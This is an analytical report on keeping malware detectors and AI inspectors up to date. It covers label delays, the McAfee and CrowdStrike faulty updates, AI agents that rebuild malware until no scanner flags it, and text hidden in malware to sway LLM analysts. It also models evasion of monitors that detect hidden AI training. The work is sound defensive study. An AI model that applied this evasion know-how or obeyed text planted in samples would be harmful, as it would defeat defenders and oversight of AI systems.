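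Other sources also show how slowly verdicts settle. Joyce and colleagues checked each file within a day of its first appearance and again at least 90 days later, and made sure every apparently harmless file had a new scan after at least 30 days. For *Vendors’ reaction to undetected malware samples*, AV-Comparatives sent vendors files that their products had missed and that it had already established were malicious. After 100 days, many vendors detected all of them, but six had added detection for only about 90%.

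The challenge files in EMBER2024 show the risk of retraining too soon. No scanner flagged any of these 6,315 malicious files on the first day, so a classifier retrained on first-day verdicts would have been trained to treat them as harmless, much as if an opponent had poisoned its data. These are also the files it most needs to learn to detect.

Waiting for labels to settle also hurts performance, and Drebin's quarterly scores give a rough idea of how much. If labels take three months to settle, even a classifier that retrains every month has no training data less than three months old. Drebin was in that position in the second quarter of 2015, when its AUT was 0.74, hardly lower than at the start. If labels take a year, the classifier is in Drebin's position in early 2016, when its AUT was 0.50. On these figures, a three-month delay would have done little harm, while a full year would have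 cancelled most of the benefit of retraining. A defender whose opponents adapt within days, as spammers did at Hotmail, can't count on nine stable months.

Companies can combine quick labels with slow ones. Analysts could examine a few dozen uncertain files by hand each month, and the rest of the classifier's training examples could come from verdicts at least 90 days old. Manual labels are expensive, but they are the only ones in these studies that a defender can get without waiting for other companies to settle on a verdict.

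### Retraining only when something has changed

Retraining monthly may waste effort in quiet periods. Since Drebin barely changed in its first nine months, a defender could have saved most of that year's labels by retraining only when the classifier showed signs of drift. But drift is hard to notice. The obvious sign is a falling detection rate, but measuring it requires the labels the defender is trying to save, and they arrive late.

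A system like Transcendent could give an earlier warning, because it does not need labels to find apps that fit the training data badly. If it normally sets aside 10% of new apps but sets aside 25% in one month, something has probably changed, and the defender can label a sample to find out what. This would work best for sudden changes. It would do little to catch malware that closely resembles harmless apps, because that malware fits the training data well.

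An opponent who knows about the trigger can also exploit it. They can change the malware gradually so that no single month looks unusual, as in the attack that Huang and colleagues described. Or they can submit large numbers of strange but harmless apps, causing false alarms that use up labelling capacity. At 80 labels a day, only 1,760 such apps would occupy an average company for a working month of 22 days.

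## Two rushed security updates that disabled the computers they protected

The retraining experiments did not include any delay between finishing a new version of a detector and putting it into use. A vendor with millions of customers first has to make sure an update won't damage their computers, and customers go without the new protection during those checks. Two security companies, McAfee in April 2010 and CrowdStrike in July 2024, each sent out an update with a serious fault that testing had missed. Many computers could no longer start properly, so the companies could not simply repair them with another update.

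### McAfee's update of April 2010

At 9 a.m. Eastern time on 21 April 2010, McAfee released virus definition file 5958, one of its almost daily signature updates. The file included detection for a virus called Wecorl.a. According to IT World Canada's *The McAfee update mess explained*, it also matched svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run many of its services, on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3 and version 8.7 of McAfee's scanner. The scanner quarantined or deleted svchost.exe, and the computers then crashed and restarted repeatedly. Most also lost their network connection.

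McAfee initially said that the update had passed its quality tests. The next day, it told customers that those tests had not included Service Pack 3 with version 8.7, the combination that failed, according to Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout*. AFP's *McAfee* (2010) reports that a McAfee executive blamed a recent change to the test environment. In a question session described in 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), a McAfee engineer said that a colleague had altered the test environment to match a government customer's computers and nobody had changed it back. This account is second-hand, but it fits both official statements.

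A list of known harmless files that the scanner must never flag could have prevented the damage even without a proper test. The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010) notes that antivirus companies already used such lists and asks why McAfee's failed.

McAfee had removed the file from its servers for corporate customers by 1:56 p.m., when Krebs on Security (2010) published McAfee's statement. The file was available for less than five hours but still spread widely. Reed (2010), in *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System*, reports that about 8,000 of the university's 25,000 medical computers went down at around 11 a.m., two hours after the release. Many organizations used a central McAfee tool to send new definitions to all their computers at once. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* points out that this tool apparently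 spread the faulty file faster but could not undo the damage because the affected computers were offline.

McAfee estimated that the fault had affected less than 0.5% of its business accounts. This makes the damage sound smaller than it was, because one account can cover a whole company. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* cites a report of 50,000 failed computers at a single multinational, and Dark Reading cites 17,000 at a Swedish telephone company and 10,000 in Swedish municipalities. Adding the University of Michigan's computers brings the total from these four reports to 85,000. According to CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem*, about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating non-trauma patients in their emergency rooms.

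Technicians had to repair the computers one at a time. McAfee estimated late the next day that most were working again. Criminals also targeted people searching for a fix. Prince (2010) reports in *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach* that the antivirus company ESET found malicious sites among the top Google results.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike released new versions of its security program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent out Rapid Response Content, which defines the suspicious behaviour the program looks for, without these stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the faulty content went out at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. Customers who had stayed on an older version as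 a precaution still received it, and it could crash any Windows version of the program from 7.11 onward.

The CrowdStrike update added two patterns for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that each pattern had 21 fields to compare with information about an event, but the program supplied only 20 values. Every earlier pattern accepted anything in the last field, so the program had never looked up the missing value. One of the new patterns required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list in memory, and crashed. Because it was running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

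CrowdStrike's checks missed the mismatch for almost five months:

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Building the program | The build tools did not compare the number of fields with the number of values |
| Automated tests | All 12 test cases accepted anything in the 21st field |
| Stress test in March | The test pattern accepted any value |
| Validation of the new content | The validator assumed that the program supplied 21 values |
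| Earlier use by customers | Four earlier patterns accepted anything in the 21st field |
| Check while running | The program did not confirm that a value existed before reading it |

CrowdStrike says it released the new patterns partly because the earlier ones had worked. That was weak evidence that the new ones were safe, because none of the earlier ones had used the field that caused the crash.

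CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services.

By 29 July, the number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike was about 99% of what it had been before the update, a difference about the size of the normal week-to-week variation. The figure includes computers that never crashed, so it doesn't show exactly how many of the 8.5 million that crashed were working again. Still, it took days to repair the damage, which was done in little more than an hour.

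### What a small first group would have changed

In a staged release, the vendor sends an update to a small group of computers and watches for problems before sending it to the rest. If a vendor protects 10 million computers and first updates a random 1% of them, an update that crashes every computer it reaches disables 100,000 instead of 10 million, provided the vendor notices in time. But when the update is sound, the delay leaves the other 9.9 million computers without its protection. If the update protects against an attack that infects one in 100,000 unprotected computers each hour, about 99 more computers are infected for each hour of delay.

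| | No first group | 1% held for one hour | 1% held for one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers disabled if the update is faulty | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Extra infections if the update is sound | 0 | 99 | About 2,380 |

If an infection is as bad as a crash, the hold is worthwhile on average when

chance of a fault × share of computers it disables > hourly infection rate × hours held

If a faulty update disables every computer, the one-hour hold is worthwhile when more than one update in 100,000 is faulty, and the one-day hold only when more than about one in 4,200 is.

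McAfee's numbering gives a rough idea of how often serious faults occur. SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee 4715 DAT False Positive Deletion Reports Follow-up* describes an earlier file, number 4715, that wrongly identified many programs as a virus. At least two of the next 1,243 files disabled computers. One was the last of them, 5958, and Virus Bulletin's *Serious false positive hits users of old McAfee engines* (2009) describes the other, which affected only an old version of the scanner. That is about one file in 620, which would justify even a one-day hold if each fault disabled every computer. If each disabled only 0.5% of them, the left side of the formula would be about 0.8 in 100,000, and even a one-hour hold would not quite be worthwhile.

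That result depends on the invented infection rate, which is high. At one in 100,000 per hour, a single attack would infect about 8% of unprotected computers in a year. Most malware presumably spreads much less widely, so a short hold would usually allow fewer infections than in the example. But some attacks, like the short spam campaigns described earlier, end so quickly that a one-hour hold could make the update useless for 99% of customers.

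A one-hour hold would probably have been enough to catch CrowdStrike's fault, because the program crashed the next time Windows notified it of a relevant event. It is less certain that an hour would have caught McAfee's, since Krebs on Security reports that the main complaint thread on McAfee's forum began at 9:54 a.m., apparently 54 minutes after the release. A one-day hold would also have covered computers that were switched off for the first hour.

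It also matters which computers get the update first. A first group without Windows XP Service Pack 3 would not have revealed McAfee's fault, however long the hold lasted. A random group of 100,000 would include about 100 computers with a setup that only one in 1,000 customers uses, but a group of volunteers might include none.

### Letting others go first

Customers can also delay updates. Rothman (2010), in *Who DAT McAfee Fail?*, compares three policies: install every update automatically, test each one first, or wait a day or two for news of problems. Rothman thinks that there are too many updates to test each one, and that waiting makes sense for most companies. But 404 Tech Support asks what would happen if everybody waited. Nobody would discover a faulty update during the delay, and it would disable their computers a day or two later. A vendor that runs a staged release avoids this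 problem by choosing which customers get the update first.

The argument for releasing updates quickly is that nearly all of them work. McAfee's head of support said the company had protected customers this way "thousands and thousands of times before", according to ITPro's *McAfee apologises as update cripples Windows XP PCs*. The Gartner analyst John Pescatore told IT World Canada that companies had routinely tested antivirus updates seven or eight years earlier, but had largely stopped as vendors sped up their releases to keep pace with new malware. If companies tested every update again, some would get infected by malware that an available update could have stopped, and those infections would be harder to count than computers that all crash on the same morning.

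The danger added by holding an update also depends on how long the update took to write. Rothman says a signature for a previously unknown attack usually takes 8 to 18 hours. Holding it for one hour extends the period without protection by about 6–13%, while holding it for a day more than doubles that period. An emergency signature may therefore justify a shorter hold than a routine one. CrowdStrike's faulty content was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, not to fix an emergency, so a one-day hold would probably have done customers very little harm.

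### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, made the program check that a value exists before reading it, and began testing every field with specific values. It also began releasing Rapid Response Content in stages, monitoring the results before sending it to each larger group. Customers can now choose when and where to install the content. Staged release is the most important of these changes, because it can also limit the damage from faults that nobody has thought to test for.

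Microsoft extended this approach to other vendors. In September 2024, it discussed gradual updates with security companies at a meeting described in its *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024). By June 2025, it required gradual updates, monitoring and incident-response tests from members of its programme for makers of Windows security products. CrowdStrike said it met all the new standards, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025).

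It is unclear how much these changes have slowed protection. Neither CrowdStrike's root cause analysis nor Microsoft's 2025 announcement specifies how long each group must wait. If a vendor updates 1% of its customers' computers, then 10%, 50% and 100%, at one-hour intervals, half the computers wait three hours. In June 2026, Microsoft's overview of the initiative advertised "60% faster update adoption" but did not compare how quickly urgent security content reached customers before and after the new rules.

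Microsoft is also helping vendors move their products out of the kernel, where an error is less likely to crash the whole computer. It planned to give some of them a preview of the necessary Windows features in July 2025, and by June 2026 its overview listed these features as part of Windows. The move could make detection harder, since a security product in the kernel can see activity across the system and start before most other programs. ESET insisted in 2024 that products must keep the option of kernel access to detect future threats. Leaving the kernel also wouldn't prevent a failure like McAfee's if the scanner could still remove essential Windows files.

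A better way to repair computers would help in both situations. Microsoft's quick machine recovery, announced for release in summer 2025, lets a computer that cannot start Windows download a repair through a separate recovery system. Microsoft turned it on by default for home editions of Windows 11, but on the Pro and Enterprise editions, which businesses typically use, an administrator has to turn it on before a failure.

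## Malware that AI agents rebuild when it is detected

An antivirus company has to make sure an update won't disable its customers' computers. An evader who alters a piece of malware risks much less, because a version that doesn't run wastes only one attempt. Evaders were slowed mostly by the skilled work of deciding what to change after a product flagged a file. Mutation engines automated some of that work in the 1990s, and services such as Scan4You automated the testing. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers began to find evaders who left the remaining decisions to language models.

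### Malware that calls a language model

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes five pieces of malware that use AI in new ways. Google had seen three of them in real operations and considered the other two experimental. One of the experimental ones, PROMPTFLUX, sent requests to Google's Gemini model for new versions of the malware's code, probably so that existing signatures would no longer match. One variant was meant to rewrite its entire source code every hour.

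The metamorphic viruses of around 2000 contained their own rewriting rules, which researchers could study once they had a copy. PROMPTFLUX used Gemini to rewrite its code, so a copy of it is much less useful for predicting the next version. But it had to contact Gemini to do this, and according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), Google's team found it by searching files on VirusTotal for code that called Gemini. Google then disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

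PROMPTFLUX was not yet a working threat. Google judged that it could not compromise a victim's device or network, and its author had switched off a self-rewriting function. The author kept uploading new versions to VirusTotal, probably to test them, which gave antivirus companies a copy of each one.

By contrast, APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL in real attacks on Ukraine. Google Threat Intelligence Group says this was the first time it saw malware query a language model in a live operation. The malware got its commands for collecting documents and system information from the model instead of containing them. That may make the file look less suspicious, but the malware didn't rewrite itself when a security product detected it.

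Google's later updates describe wider use of AI but do not establish how well it helps malware avoid detection. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers had become more productive at developing malware in late 2025. The May edition described a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of generative models.

### The rebuild loop of GTG-20006

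In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described a group, GTG-20006, that kept the AI on its own side of the operation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers the group's conduct typical of Russian state espionage and consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group.

GTG-20006's tools included two families of Windows malware, a kit for attacking phones, and a program that stole passwords saved in browsers. Its AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with software, monitored whether security products detected the malware. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware, and they were set up to continue until no product flagged it. Because the agents did this before the malware was delivered to victims, it presumably did not need to call a language model from the victim's computer,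 so a search like the one that found PROMPTFLUX would have missed it.

Anthropic says the human operator stepped in mainly to revise the written instructions that drove the AI workflows. In most of the hacking operations Anthropic describes, people also chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic is less clear about how independently the agents rebuilt the malware. It writes in one passage that they did so "autonomously", but in another that the group used Claude to find, modify and redeploy the parts that security products had flagged.

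The targets included government ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group was especially interested in military drones. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a campaign that "hit" more than 20 organizations, but Anthropic's count also covers planning and reconnaissance, so there may have been fewer victims. The group took mail records from at least eight organizations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

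These thefts are weak evidence that the rebuild loop worked. The group got in mainly through phishing that abused the normal sign-in process for cloud email, and it reached the identity records with stolen login details. Antivirus products have little to detect when an intruder logs in, so the group could have taken much of this data even if every product had recognized its malware.

Some of the malware was also designed to stop a victim's computer from receiving security updates, so the computer would never get a new signature for the malware even if a vendor wrote one within hours. In the 2015 AV-Comparatives test, products without updates still stopped an average of 75% of new malware, but that figure is too optimistic for malware whose makers had already checked it against security products. Detection on the vendor's own servers might still work, unless the malware blocked that too. An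 organization that monitors its computers centrally could also notice that one had stopped updating. Anthropic does not say how many computers were cut off this way.

Anthropic also doesn't say how long the loop ran, how many times the agents rebuilt a tool, how long a rebuild took, or which security products the tools got past. Its hacking cases span December 2025 to August 2026, but it doesn't say when in that period the loop ran.

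### Who pays for each detection

A new detection signature used to force an espionage group to spend time and money replacing its tools. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because agents can now replace the tools. It says capable attackers can, "at least in theory", get past traditional detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them.

A simple model shows why the speed of rebuilding matters. Suppose a signature reaches customers d hours after a new version of the malware comes into use, and the evader needs r hours from then to replace it. The cycle then repeats, so

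share of time the evader has an undetected version = d / (d + r)

Rothman estimated that writing a signature against a previously unknown attack took 8 to 18 hours. The table uses both ends of that range as values of d, which assumes the vendor gets a specimen immediately. The rebuild times are invented.

| Time to rebuild | Signature after 18 hours | Signature after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 10% | 5% |
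| One day | 43% | 25% |
| One hour | 95% | 89% |

If rebuilding takes a week, cutting the signature delay from 18 hours to 8 more than halves the time in which the evader has an undetected version, but the cut barely matters if rebuilding takes an hour. An evader who keeps a spare version ready always has an undetected one. So Anthropic's argument is sound for signatures, because writing one takes the defender as much work as before but gives much less protection.

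The argument is weaker for other kinds of detection. Anthropic refers at one point to "static detections alone", which are based on how a file looks. A rebuilt password stealer still has to read the saved passwords, so behavioural detection can still catch it. A detection can also alert the victim to the intrusion, and the victim still has that warning after the malware is rebuilt. Investigators may then find the stolen accounts and the servers behind the attack.

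Anthropic has not published what the loop cost to run or how much human time it took, so outsiders can't check how much the costs have shifted. Some attackers may pay nothing for computing. In another case Anthropic reported, a hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys to AI services, which billed the keys' owners. Anthropic doesn't say that GTG-20006 used stolen keys.

Defenders can automate their work too, as they did with emulation. But Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that they cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One reason may be that a defender who let AI agents write and release updates without checks would risk another failure like McAfee's or CrowdStrike's.

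The NCSC is more optimistic about the long run. In its annual report, it says it expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they control the systems under attack (described in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Defenders can add monitoring, change the systems and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, but the agency says they will have to invest to realize this advantage. It also thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028.

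GTG-20006 also helped defenders by running its loop on Claude, a commercial model, where Anthropic could see it, much as Trend Micro could see the web addresses that Scan4You's customers tested. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation and shared what it learned with authorities and other companies where appropriate. But an evader can run an open model on private computers, where no AI company sees the requests. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui as saying that even older open models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome, have worked well enough for many attackers. GTG-20006 didn't need the most advanced models either. Anthropic found that the hackers in its report had used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but not its Fable or Mythos models.

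All this evidence comes from Anthropic's view of its own platform. Anthropic could see what the group asked Claude to do and what Claude produced, so it is a good source on whether the loop existed, but a weaker one on how the malware fared against security products on victims' computers. According to Anthropic, Microsoft had independently described the group's attacks on hotel Wi-Fi users in July 2026, but this doesn't confirm the rebuild loop. Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they don't show how common such loops are.

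### What has reached real computers

The best counter-evidence comes from *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and searched for them in data from customers' computers. Only 12 samples, or 3%, had appeared there, and the company's products detected all 12. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, samples organizations had used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached.

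Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how the malware runs, so existing behavioural detection still works. For example, one of the 12 samples posed as a recipe application, appeared at more than 50 organizations, and had a valid-looking digital signature that at first kept static detection from flagging it. The products caught it because few programs in those organizations came from the same signer, its contents appeared compressed or encrypted, and the company's sandbox classified it as malware.

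There are three reasons why these results don't contradict Anthropic's account:

- The data from customers' computers covers December 2024 to June 2025, so it ends before any of Anthropic's cases begin.
- The researchers searched for the exact fingerprints of 405 known files. Malware that agents rebuild gets a new fingerprint each time, so this method would miss a rebuilt version unless somebody had already found it and added it to the collection.
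- Few of the 12 samples tested AI's ability to evade anything. Seven were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several researchers think people wrote partly with AI. Unit 42 included some of the others mainly because they posed as AI products or arrived alongside AI-themed lures.

The result of 12 detections out of 12 also comes from a small sample. Even if the samples had been independent, a product that missed 22% of such malware would catch all 12 about one time in twenty. Seven of the samples were related FunkSec versions, which makes the result even less informative.

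Unit 42 sees signs that AI speeds up malware development, citing the seven versions that FunkSec's author compiled in six days. That speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because Graziano and colleagues found a developer who had compiled three versions of a program within 15 minutes, years before language models could write malware.

More recently, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks by people without such tools. But the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

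The NCSC's finding is about how attackers break in, for instance through outdated software, and only indirectly about whether they can hide malware afterwards. It shows that most organizations would gain more from fixing known weaknesses than from worrying about self-rebuilding malware. The agency also describes current tools as noisy, which makes them easy to detect, and warns that future tools may be stealthier. This description is subject to a selection effect, since an agency is most likely to hear about noisy attacks.

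Johnson reports that attackers increasingly build malware separately for each target, which makes samples harder to group into families. A signature made from one victim's sample may therefore be of little use in detecting the program sent to the next victim, even if no AI agent rebuilds the malware.

The NCSC's assessment may soon be out of date. The agency followed its November post with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December. By then, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, and the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". Skill at breaking into a test network doesn't necessarily help an agent avoid detection, but an agent that is better at finding flaws in software may also be better at finding them in a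 detector.

### Malware aimed at the analyst

Some attackers already use AI to look for such flaws. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that studied a major intrusion detection product, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and confirmed them in its own lab. Anthropic doesn't report that the group used them against a victim.

An easier approach targets the language models that now help to analyse suspicious files. These models read text inside the file, and malware authors have begun to include text meant to influence the models' judgement. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports that Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, found 84 such samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The text has no effect on what the malware does. The oldest of the four families is FRUITSHELL, one of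 the programs that Google had seen in real operations.

The idea has spread by copying. Over 15 months, Talos found the wording from FRUITSHELL in nine other scripts, which it attributes to at least four actors. Adding a few lines of text takes almost no effort, so these actors may have used the wording without knowing whether it worked.

Text placed in malware to sway a language model's verdict often fails. In Talos's tests, the most effective versions swayed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That is too unreliable for an attacker who needs one particular file to get through, but it would be a serious failure rate for an organization that relied on a language model alone. If a separate behavioural check also examines each file, and either check can flag it, the text helps the attacker only with files that the behavioural check misses.

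Fetterman argues that this technique is always detectable, because the text has to be readable for a language model to act on it. Defenders can indeed always read the text too, though a search for known phrases would miss new wording. Text that appears to address an AI analyst is still a useful warning sign, because harmless programs have little reason to include it.

Fetterman advises keeping AI in the analysis process but building it to treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. This is difficult because the model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together and can confuse the two.

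## How often an AI inspector would need updating

An AI inspector would have to read much material written by the party it inspects, so it would share the weakness of the language models that analyse malware. There appears to be no published record of an AI inspector that worked for years against a party trying to evade it. The spam and malware records allow only rough estimates of how often one would need updating. The two calculations below do not come from any published study. They use very simple assumptions, so they are more useful for showing what affects the update rate than for estimating it.

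### Gradual drift

The longest record of decay comes from Drebin, the Android classifier that Kan and colleagues trained on apps from 2014 and tested on the next four years. Suppose a detector's F1 score starts at 0.85, as Drebin's did when the researchers ignored dates, and falls exponentially towards 0.35 at a rate of 0.65 a year. After t years without an update, the score is

F1 = 0.35 + 0.50 × e^(−0.65t)

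The part of the score above 0.35 shrinks by about 48% each year, so the loss is fastest at the start.

| Year after training | Average from the formula | Drebin's measured average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The close match doesn't prove the formula right, because its constants come from the same figures. The formula also fits the first year less well than it appears to in the table. It gives 0.81, 0.74 and 0.68 for the first three quarters, while Drebin stayed at about 0.74 for nine months and then dropped.

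If every update brought the score back to 0.85, the formula would give the averages below. The last two columns allow for label delay.

| Time between updates | Labels at once | Labels after three months | Labels after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Three months | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Six months | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| One year | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

With monthly updates and immediate labels, Drebin actually averaged 0.79, not 0.84, so updates do not restore full quality. By the formula, each update brought it back only to about 0.80. This is expected, because the starting figure of 0.85 came from a test with shuffled dates, where Drebin could train on apps newer than the ones it was tested on, which is impossible in real use.

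Monthly updates handle drift only slightly better than quarterly ones. A long wait for reliable labels does much more harm, so whoever runs an inspector should probably pay for faster labels before more frequent updates.

### Deliberate evasion

The simple model for GTG-20006's rebuild loop, which Anthropic discovered, also works for other kinds of evasion. If an evader needs time a to find a gap in the detector and the defender then needs time r to close it,

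share of time a gap is open = r / (a + r)

| Evader finds a gap in | Defender closes it in | Share of time a gap is open |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 day | 3% |
| 1 hour | 1 day | 96% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% |

No single update rate is fast enough against every evader. To keep gaps open no more than 5% of the time, the defender has to close each gap in a nineteenth of the time the evader takes to find a new one. That is about 38 hours if the evader takes 30 days, but only about three minutes if the evader takes an hour. This includes the time to notice the gap, which may be longer than the rest of the response.

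Both calculations leave out the downsides of updates, including the risk of a faulty one like McAfee's or CrowdStrike's. The drift formula also leaves out sudden changes, although Drebin's record had many. The evasion formula assumes that there is only one gap at a time, so the evader has none in reserve, and that the defender eventually notices it.

The share of time is also not always the right measure, because some violations take a while to complete. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban large AI training runs, calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about two years to reach the prohibited size. With 1,600 chips working equally efficiently, a run would take about a week. If a gap opens every 31 days and inspectors close it within a day, the run has to stop between gaps and would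 take at least seven months. If closing a gap takes 30 days, the run can finish during the first one.

### Five rounds against a monitor for AI chips

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, measured a contest of this kind for one task an AI inspector might have. Their classifier labels a chip as either training an AI model or doing something else, such as running a finished model. It uses nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power use and temperature, without access to the model or its data. Over five rounds, the researchers invented 20 families of disguise for training runs and retrained the classifier after each round. The table shows the share of disguised training the classifier detected.

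| Round | Classifier from the round before | Retrained, familiar disguises | Retrained, unfamiliar disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, evader knows the classifier | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

In round 3, the previous round's classifier caught only about half of the disguised training. Retraining always raised detection of familiar disguises to 100%, but that is weak evidence of how well the classifier will detect the next disguise. The figures in the last column are a better guide. They improved until round 4, then fell when the evader could examine how the classifier worked.

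The rounds have no dates, so they can't supply values for a and r. The same team designed both the disguises and the defence, and a government with a large budget might come up with stranger disguises. Still, the results suggest that an inspector of this kind would need updating after almost every new idea an evader has.

Drift was a much smaller problem. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight types of chip and tested it on a ninth, it was right at least 99% of the time. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), which used physical measurements, similarly found that an unfamiliar evasion strategy was a greater challenge than an unfamiliar AI model. The evasion formula therefore matters more than the drift formula for such inspectors, though a new way of training AI could change that. The draft treaty lets its technical body develop new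 inspection methods partly because unexpected advances might defeat the old ones.

Anyone trying to evade this monitor also faces a physical limit. According to Rahman and Tajdari, training a model on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. An evader can spread that energy use over a longer period or train less, but cannot avoid it. A rule based on energy should therefore last longer than most, like a behavioural rule against ransomware, provided the chip's owner cannot falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware prevents this.

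### Few parties, and how much they can test

Unlike a spammer who loses an account, a government or an AI company can't come back under a new name. An inspector would also deal with only a few parties, so fewer people would be looking for gaps, and they might have no market like Scan4You's for sharing that work. These differences mean an inspector would need updating less often, but how much less is uncertain, because a government can put much more skill and money into finding one gap than most spammers can.

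The inspector's design can also limit how often an adversary can test it. The LessWrong post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes running a language model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. Both parties agree on the questions and send in private data, and only the agreed answers come out. In the post's example, a check releases a single yes or no each week. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed 3,083 test messages to find words that a naive Bayes filter treated as innocent, which would take 59 years at one answer a week.

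But the post also calls for a publicly available model, so that both parties can examine it. The inspected party could then test an identical copy as often as it likes, and the weekly limit would no longer offer any protection. In Rahman and Tajdari's fifth round, some of the disguises built with knowledge of the classifier escaped it 94% of the time. A public inspector would therefore need updating more often, probably much more often, since access to the model could cut the time an evader needs from months to hours.

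A reader's comment on the post suggests keeping the model secret instead. To make up for the loss of trust, five auditing companies from five countries could each supply a model, and a result would be released only if three of the models produced it. This repeats the old argument over secret signatures, except that an inspected party has to worry that a secret inspector might also be spying. An antivirus customer can accept a secret detector because the vendor is on the customer's side.

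### Few examples of violations

Antivirus companies receive hundreds of thousands of malicious files a day, while an AI inspector might encounter only a handful of real violations, or none, in all its time in use. Its operators would then have to invent violations to train it on, as Rahman and Tajdari did, and update it before anyone had used the trick for real. They would have to update it more often as a result, because if they waited for a real example, the violation that mattered most might already have happened.

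Privacy rules can make the shortage worse. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor answers questions about private data inside a sealed environment, and a cap on the questions limits leaks to about 80 bits per session, equivalent to 80 yes-or-no answers. The cap protects the inspected party, but it also stops the auditor's operators from taking away detailed examples for retraining, like the recordings of more than 1,400 runs used to train Rahman and Tajdari's classifier.

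One way around the shortage is to check whether a party is doing the work it declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the electric current a chip draws with recordings of the declared work. This needs no examples of cheating, or even of ordinary training. In the published tests, a classifier trained on examples did nearly as well. The classifier caught every instance of undeclared work running alongside declared work, and its worst result on any run was 76%. But a classifier gives no guarantee for declared work it has never seen.

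The comparison method also needs new recordings whenever the declared work changes. How often it needs updating therefore depends partly on the inspected party, which could change its work often to keep the inspectors busy. An agreement could discourage this by limiting how often a party may file a new declaration.

### Looking at old records again

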